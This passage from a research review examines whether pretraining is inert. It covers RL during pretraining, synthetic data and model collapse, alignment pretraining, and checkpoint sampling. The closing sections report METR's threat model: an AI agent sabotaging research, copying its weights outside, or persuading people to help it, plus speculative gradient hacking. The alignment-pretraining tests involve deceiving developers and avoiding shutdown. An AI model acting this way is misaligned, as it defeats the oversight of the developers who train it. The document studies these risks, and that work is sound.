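| Judge picks original or rewrite | 5.3 | 25.8 | 96.4 |
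| Judge picks sample or rewrite | 32.4 | 12.1 | 97.5 |

Only the last row uses the model's samples. The samples greatly improved the quality of ordinary text, but almost all of the safety improvement came from the rewrites. On unsafe prefixes, the version without samples did better.

A control experiment shows why the samples need a judge. When the pretrained model trained on one of its own samples at a time without a judge, its win rate fell from 50 percent to 2.0 percent on ordinary prefixes and to 0.2 percent on unsafe ones. The model had written both the text and the target, so nothing corrected its errors. Its output became meaningless strings of words and symbols, which the safety test still counted as safe.

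Judging probably takes a large share of the compute. With 16 samples, comparing every pair takes 120 judgments per prefix, or 30,720 per step at the team's batch size of 256. In the quality experiments, the judge had about 80 times as many parameters as the model being trained. Comparing every sample with a single reference took less compute but gave worse results. The samples added about 524,000 tokens per step.

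### Starting from early checkpoints

These studies leave open how much ordinary pretraining a model needs before it can learn from its own samples. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, tested this directly. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, about a fifth of them mathematics, and saved checkpoints along the way. From each checkpoint they started separate training runs on the same mathematics problems:

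- reinforcement learning alone, with GRPO and a reward for the correct final answer
- supervised training on one worked solution per problem
- supervised training on all the available solutions, about 23 per problem
- supervised training of either kind, followed by reinforcement learning.

The pretraining run itself used ordinary next-token prediction throughout. Reinforcement learning branched off from it, and the resulting models did not return to pretraining.

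Gains appeared very early. After 4 billion tokens, the checkpoint solved about 2 percent of GSM8K problems on the first attempt, and reinforcement learning raised this to about 18 percent. The checkpoint had trained on only a fifth of the roughly 20 billion tokens that one common rule of thumb recommends for a model of this size. From 10 billion tokens onwards, reinforcement learning alone, with no worked solutions at that stage of training, beat supervised training on one solution per problem and matched the usual sequence of supervised training followed by reinforcement learning.

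The 18 percent figure is a best case, since the early results come from the best of four random seeds, according to the team's February 2026 blog post, *RL Excursions During Pre-Training*. Between 4 and 10 billion tokens, some runs barely improved, depending on the seed. Successful and failed runs had nearly identical rewards during training, so the training reward didn't show which runs were failing. In one failed run, the model's reward on new problems came only from the small bonus for correct formatting. These failures disappeared by 10 billion tokens.

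On GSM8K, a model trained with supervision on all 23 solutions per problem was more likely than one trained with reinforcement learning to find a right answer within 8 or 32 attempts. The varied solutions apparently taught it approaches it would not have found by sampling.

The other shortfall was on MATH, a set of competition problems. Reinforcement learning improved every checkpoint but did not match supervised training. The February post says it never catches up, but the June paper qualifies this with two further pretraining runs. A 4-billion-parameter model started from higher scores but gained no more from reinforcement learning. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematical and reasoning text to the 1-billion-parameter model's pretraining made the gains from reinforcement learning much larger. Reinforcement learning then matched supervised training on MATH but still trailed the usual two-stage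 sequence, though by less than before.

More than a billion of the added tokens were solutions to MATH-style problems. The model therefore still learned from worked solutions, but earlier, through teacher forcing. This fits another of the team's findings, that checkpoints that could solve more problems before reinforcement learning could generally solve more afterwards.

Researchers have debated whether reinforcement learning teaches a model new solutions or only makes it choose its existing ones more reliably. Bansal and colleagues found that the answer depends on the order of training. After supervised training, reinforcement learning raised the model's chance of solving a problem on the first attempt but slightly lowered its chance of solving it within 32 attempts. When it started earlier, without supervised training beforehand, it raised both. Reinforcement learning also left the model's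 scores outside mathematics almost unchanged, while supervised training lowered them by 4 to 8 points on average.

The team then tried averaging a reinforcement learning update and a supervised update at each step. Among methods that used one solution per problem, the combination gave the best chance of success within 32 attempts and preserved the model's other abilities. However, the model's first attempts were less accurate than with either method alone.

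Reinforcement learning took several days, about as long as pretraining the model on all 50 billion tokens, while supervised training took a few hours. Each reinforcement learning step could use up to 33.6 million sampled tokens, compared with 2.1 million stored tokens in a pretraining step. Using 5 samples per problem instead of 64 eventually gave about the same accuracy and usually needed less compute.

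### How widely developers use these methods

Only Tan and colleagues replaced ordinary pretraining from the first step, in runs that trained a small model from random weights. In the 12-billion-parameter Nemotron experiment, RLP replaced the next-token loss for the final 250 million tokens, after about 20 trillion tokens of ordinary training. Dong and colleagues applied their method after pretraining had finished, as did Li and colleagues.

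*From P(y|x) to P(y)* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "pre-train space" method that, despite its name, is a variation on reinforcement learning after pretraining and does not change pretraining itself. The method also starts from finished Qwen3 models. The model samples answers to questions as usual, but the update changes the probability of the answer without conditioning on the question.

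As of February 2026, the standard order was still pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, according to the project page *RL Excursions during Pretraining* (2026). Bansal and colleagues describe the same order in their June paper and leave open whether their results would hold for the largest models. The Olmo 3 and DeepSeek-V4 pretraining runs used stored text, but two developers are too few to show what others do.

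Compute is an obstacle to wider use. If each scored token took as much compute as it did in the RLP experiment, applying RLP to one in a thousand of the tokens in the smaller Olmo 3 model's main pretraining stage would take about 59 times the compute of the entire stage.

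## Samples that return through data, tests and people

Every step of a pretraining run can satisfy the inertness claim even though the run as a whole depends on sampled text. The formula θ′ = F(θ, B) takes the batch B as given, but someone had to assemble B and may have used a language model's output to do so. Let s be text sampled from an earlier model, or from an earlier checkpoint of the same model, and let C be the process of assembling the data. Then

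B = C(s, other sources) and θ′ = F(θ, B)

Changing s can change B and therefore the new weights, although F still draws no tokens. This can happen when the sampled text enters the corpus, or when people read it and then change the data or the run.

### Generated text in the corpus

Suppose an earlier model continued "the cat" with "ran" and someone posted the sentence online. If a developer adds that page to a training corpus, "ran" becomes the true next token for the new model. If the earlier model had sampled "sat", the new model's training batch would have been different. This is why janus's argument that pretraining doesn't reward steering weakens once models train on model-written text.

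Some developers deliberately generate training text. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes an open model with 400 billion parameters. The data company DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion tokens for its pretraining, including about 6.5 trillion of web text, 1 trillion of multilingual text and 800 billion of code. The full data mix had 20 trillion tokens, of which the model trained on 17 trillion. If all the generated text went into the mix, it made up about 40 percent. Much of the generated text is existing web pages rewritten by a model, for example as questions and answers.

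The share of generated text in pretraining data is often hard to work out. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a report on one of Nvidia's models, combines filtered web pages and generated web text in one category, which supplied about 49 percent of the tokens in the first phase of pretraining and 38 percent in the second.

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes the opposite policy. The team generated none of its 30 trillion pretraining tokens with language models and tried to remove AI-written pages from its web data. Kyle O'Brien, a safety researcher, contrasts this with other recent reports on open models, which in his impression describe heavy use of generated data.

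Even at Microsoft, language models influenced the new model's training data. Microsoft AI used them to judge the quality of some pages and to extract text from others, although these models could only keep or delete passages. Earlier models may also have influenced the proportions of the training mix, which the team chose to minimize the loss on held-out texts that included conversations between people and previous models. A different answer in one of those conversations could in principle have changed how much code the new model trained on, without ever appearing in the corpus.

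Racca, Valko and Sanyal (2026), in *Language Generation with Replay*, list several ways developers deal with generated text: data cleaning, watermarks that make it detectable, policies on synthetic data and, in some cases, "blissful ignorance". They study a theoretical learner whose past outputs keep reappearing among its training examples. Methods that resemble cleaning, watermarking and output filtering help in some of the settings they analyze and fail in others.

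### Models trained on one another's text

If each model trains on text from the one before, errors can build up. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) call this model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. Rare content disappears first. Eventually the models' output becomes much less varied and bears little resemblance to the original data.

Random sampling is enough to cause this. Suppose one token in 10,000 is a certain rare word, and each generation trains on 10,000 tokens. The chance that the word is missing from a generation's training text is (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 37 percent. A model that counts words will then give it a probability of zero, and no later generation can recover it. A neural network gives every token some probability, so the word could return, but the network also adds errors because it never fits its training text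 perfectly.

Shumailov and colleagues tested this on OPT-125m, a 125-million-parameter model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia text, then prompted it with each 64-token block to generate the next 64 tokens. They trained each later generation on the previous one's output. They measured perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the cross-entropy loss. A perplexity of 34 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens.

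Fine-tuning on real text lowered perplexity from 115 to 34. Training later generations only on generated text raised it by 20 to 28 points. When each generation also trained on a random 10 percent of the original data, the damage was minor.

The model in this experiment always continued real text, so some human writing still influenced every generation. Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, removed this influence by having OPT-125m write without a prompt. The first model's perplexity was 47. The table shows the results after ten generations. "Rare words kept" is measured in the training text.

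| Fresh human text in each generation | Perplexity | Rare words kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 102 | 59% |
| 10% | 68 | 69% |
| 30% | 56 | 81% |
| 50% | 52 | 89% |

With 10 percent fresh text, the increase in perplexity was less than half as large. Le's experiments with simple word-counting models help explain why so little fresh text has such a large effect. In one, on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, fresh text made up 10 percent of each generation's training text and contained only 15 percent as many of the rare words as the original sample. But after twelve generations, the training text as a whole still contained 49 percent as many, because the models had passed on words from earlier generations. Without fresh text, the figure was 20 percent, as expected from random sampling.

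The same calculation predicts that OPT-125m would keep 33 percent of its rare words without fresh text, but the model kept 59 percent. Every generation started from the same pretrained weights, which probably restored some of the lost words. Experiments that start from a pretrained model may therefore understate the damage.

*Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) compares models trained on their own text with matched models trained on real text. After five generations, perplexity was 2.13 times as high for a 160-million-parameter Pythia model and 1.46 times as high for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model.

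### Keeping the old data

In the worst of these results, each generation discards all the earlier data, which developers have little reason to do. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested what happens if they keep it. They pretrained models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on short children's stories, starting from new random weights in each generation. When generated stories replaced the previous dataset, the loss rose from generation to generation. When the generated stories were added to the earlier ones, the loss stayed level or fell. (The original stories were themselves the work of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.)

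Dataset size alone doesn't explain the difference. In a control experiment, the researchers generated enough text to match the size of the accumulated data but left out the original stories. The models still got worse, though more slowly.

They also explain the result mathematically, using linear regression in place of a language model. Each round of generation adds an error of about the same size. If new data replace the old, the errors add up as 1 + 1 + 1 + …, without limit. If data accumulate, the newest dataset is only 1/i of the total at generation i, so its contribution to the squared error shrinks to 1/i². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65. The control experiment corresponds to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows slowly but without limit.

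Whether accumulating data prevents collapse depends partly on how collapse is defined. Gerstgrasser and colleagues say a model avoids collapse if its error stays below some limit, but such a model can still be worse than one trained only on real text. In Le's word-counting experiments, keeping all past data preserved the rare words, but perplexity on human text rose by 30 to 40 percent. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) argues that collapse persists in the limit of very large datasets, even when only a small fraction of the data is model-generated.

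*Position* (2025), a paper on what researchers mean by model collapse, notes that they often leave out how long it takes. In the simple sampling model, the expected time until only one outcome remains is proportional to the size of the dataset, so with a million samples per generation, total collapse would take on the order of a million generations. The paper concludes that total collapse poses virtually no threat at present, although rare content disappears much sooner.

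These experiments involve many generations, but a developer who adds rewritten web pages to a corpus does something closer to a single round. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues studied that case in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), using more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters. With large amounts of data, models trained on one-third rewritten and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on ordinary web text alone. Models trained only on rewritten text were no faster. The ordinary text was unfiltered, however, so the mixture's gain over a developer's carefully filtered corpus might be smaller.

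Textbook-style documents that a model wrote from scratch did worse. Training on them alone led to notably higher loss, and mixing them with web text produced some of the patterns that theories of collapse predict. This may be because a rewritten page keeps information from its human author, while a textbook generated from a few keywords contains mostly what the model had already learned.

### Training on text about AI

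Generated text may also affect a model's behavior through its subject matter. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training on text about badly behaved AI makes a model more likely to choose bad behavior. It compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. One was trained on ordinary data and another on data with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary data plus about 1 percent of generated documents, in which AI systems behaved badly for one model and well for the other.

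The test had 4,174 scenarios in which an AI assistant had to choose between two actions. One action was misaligned, meaning that it went against what the assistant's developers or users would want, for example by deceiving them or avoiding shutdown. The first group of scenarios came from articles and podcasts, and the second came from textbooks. The generated documents covered situations similar to those in the first group but not the second. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices.

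| Training data | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 40 |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Extra documents about misaligned AI | 51 | 40 |
| Extra documents about aligned AI | 9 | 6 |

The documents about well-behaved AI had by far the largest effect, and the effect carried over to the textbook questions. The evidence that the negative documents did harm is weaker. Choosing at random would give 50 percent, so 51 percent hardly shows a preference for misaligned actions, and the textbook score didn't change.

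After further training as chatbots, and when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on positive documents chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time on the article questions, compared with 34 percent for the ordinary model. The model trained on negative documents also did better than the ordinary one.

Models other than the ones being trained, including GPT-5 Mini and versions of Olmo 3, had written all the added documents in advance. The 6.9-billion-parameter models then learned from these documents by ordinary teacher forcing. The experiment is evidence that writing about AI in the corpus can shape a model, but not that a model can shape itself through its own samples.

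A follow-up found a much narrower effect. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes training a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models, on 340 million tokens of the same documents. This training came between pretraining and reinforcement learning. On the original multiple-choice questions, the positive and negative documents shifted the answers in the expected directions, but less than before. On conversational and agentic tests, the models trained on positive and negative documents mostly performed alike. OpenAI used about a sixteenth as many of these tokens as Tice and colleagues and added them only after pretraining, so using more tokens or adding them earlier might still have had a broader effect.

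O'Brien, who worked on the original study, thinks the effect is real but is unsure whether it is among the most important risks. He also notes that, without filtering, future models will train on public discussion of AI incidents, including detailed accounts of what went wrong. A model's outputs could influence its successors even if they never entered a corpus, because people would write about what the model did.

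### Sampling from checkpoints

Karpathy's GPT-2 program printed sampled text to show how training was going, and his later project nanochat has a similar check. Willison's *nanochat* (2025) describes the project as a full ChatGPT-style system that a user can train for as little as $100. A copy of the pretraining script, *nanochat-train / scripts /base_train.py*, pauses training at intervals set by the user and has the model complete seven prompts, such as "The capital of France is". The model adds up to 16 tokens to each prompt, always choosing the most probable next token, so the check uses no random numbers. The script then prints the results and resumes training.

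The script makes no further use of these completions, and it ends the run only when it reaches the planned number of steps. Its comments mention an explosion in the loss as a possible future reason to stop, but not bad completions. But a person who reads nonsense in the completions may stop the run, change the data and restart from a saved checkpoint. The completions would then affect the final weights through that person's decision.

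Arcee's staff made decisions of this kind when they adapted the Trinity models to longer texts. Sirovatka and colleagues tested checkpoints on finding one piece of information among similar decoys in a long passage, and used the scores to decide what to adjust next. For the smallest model, training on longer sequences raised the score from 0.38 to 0.55, and further changes to the data and settings raised it to 0.86. The models' answers therefore helped determine what later versions trained on.

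Staff can also change a run without sampling from the model. Before the last phase of Trinity Large's pretraining, the team changed how the program mixed long documents into batches because they worried that parts of one document stayed together for too many steps. Smaller experiments had shown that the new method lowered the loss and made it steadier.

Microsoft AI avoids sampling in its main pretraining tests. These measure the loss on fixed text, with the true prefix at every position, as in training. The team prefers them partly because generating answers is slow and expensive. Scores on generated answers can also depend on small formatting details, and one early mistake can spoil the rest of the answer. With these tests, staff can choose data and designs using only the probabilities a model gives to stored text. A model's predictions could therefore affect its training through the people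 who measured them, even if no one ever sampled from it.

### Harm before release

The inertness claim only partly answers whether a model can do harm before its release. METR argues that safety tests just before release come too late to prevent several kinds of harm. Someone might steal the weights, or employees might misuse the unreleased model. An AI agent working inside the company might also pursue goals nobody intended, for example by sabotaging research, copying its weights to outside computers or persuading people to help it.

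Someone can steal a model's weights even if the developer has never sampled from it. METR adds that training is harder to reverse than use. A company can switch off internal access to a model, but the risk of theft remains as long as it keeps the weights. Misuse by employees and harmful actions by agents require someone to run the model, but that can happen long before release. For example, an employee can load a checkpoint halfway through pretraining and use it while training continues.

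According to one view in AI safety, weights alone only describe a mathematical function that turns text into probabilities. Most of the danger, on this view, begins when someone runs the model repeatedly on its own output and connects that output to something, such as the internet or a human reader. The inertness claim fits this view, because an ordinary pretraining step generates no text for anyone to read or any program to act on. nanochat's progress check does generate text, but the program only prints it, at most 112 tokens at a time. An agent that can write and run programs on a company's computers has far more opportunity to do harm.

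The claim is not similarly reassuring about reinforcement learning, which also takes place before release. MAI-Thinking-1 learned to use external tools during that stage, so its training involved both generating text and acting on it. METR's warning about agents causing harm during training applies much more directly to this stage than to ordinary pretraining.

More speculatively, a very capable model might affect its training or the outside world without any sampled tokens. It might influence its own updates through the probabilities it assigns, which researchers call gradient hacking, or affect the outside world through physical side effects of the computation.

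METR recommends that companies, at a minimum, test a model for dangerous abilities before using it widely inside the company. Many of these tests require the model to write answers or carry out tasks, so a developer who runs them on checkpoints during pretraining has to sample from the model. The developer may then change or stop the run because of the results.
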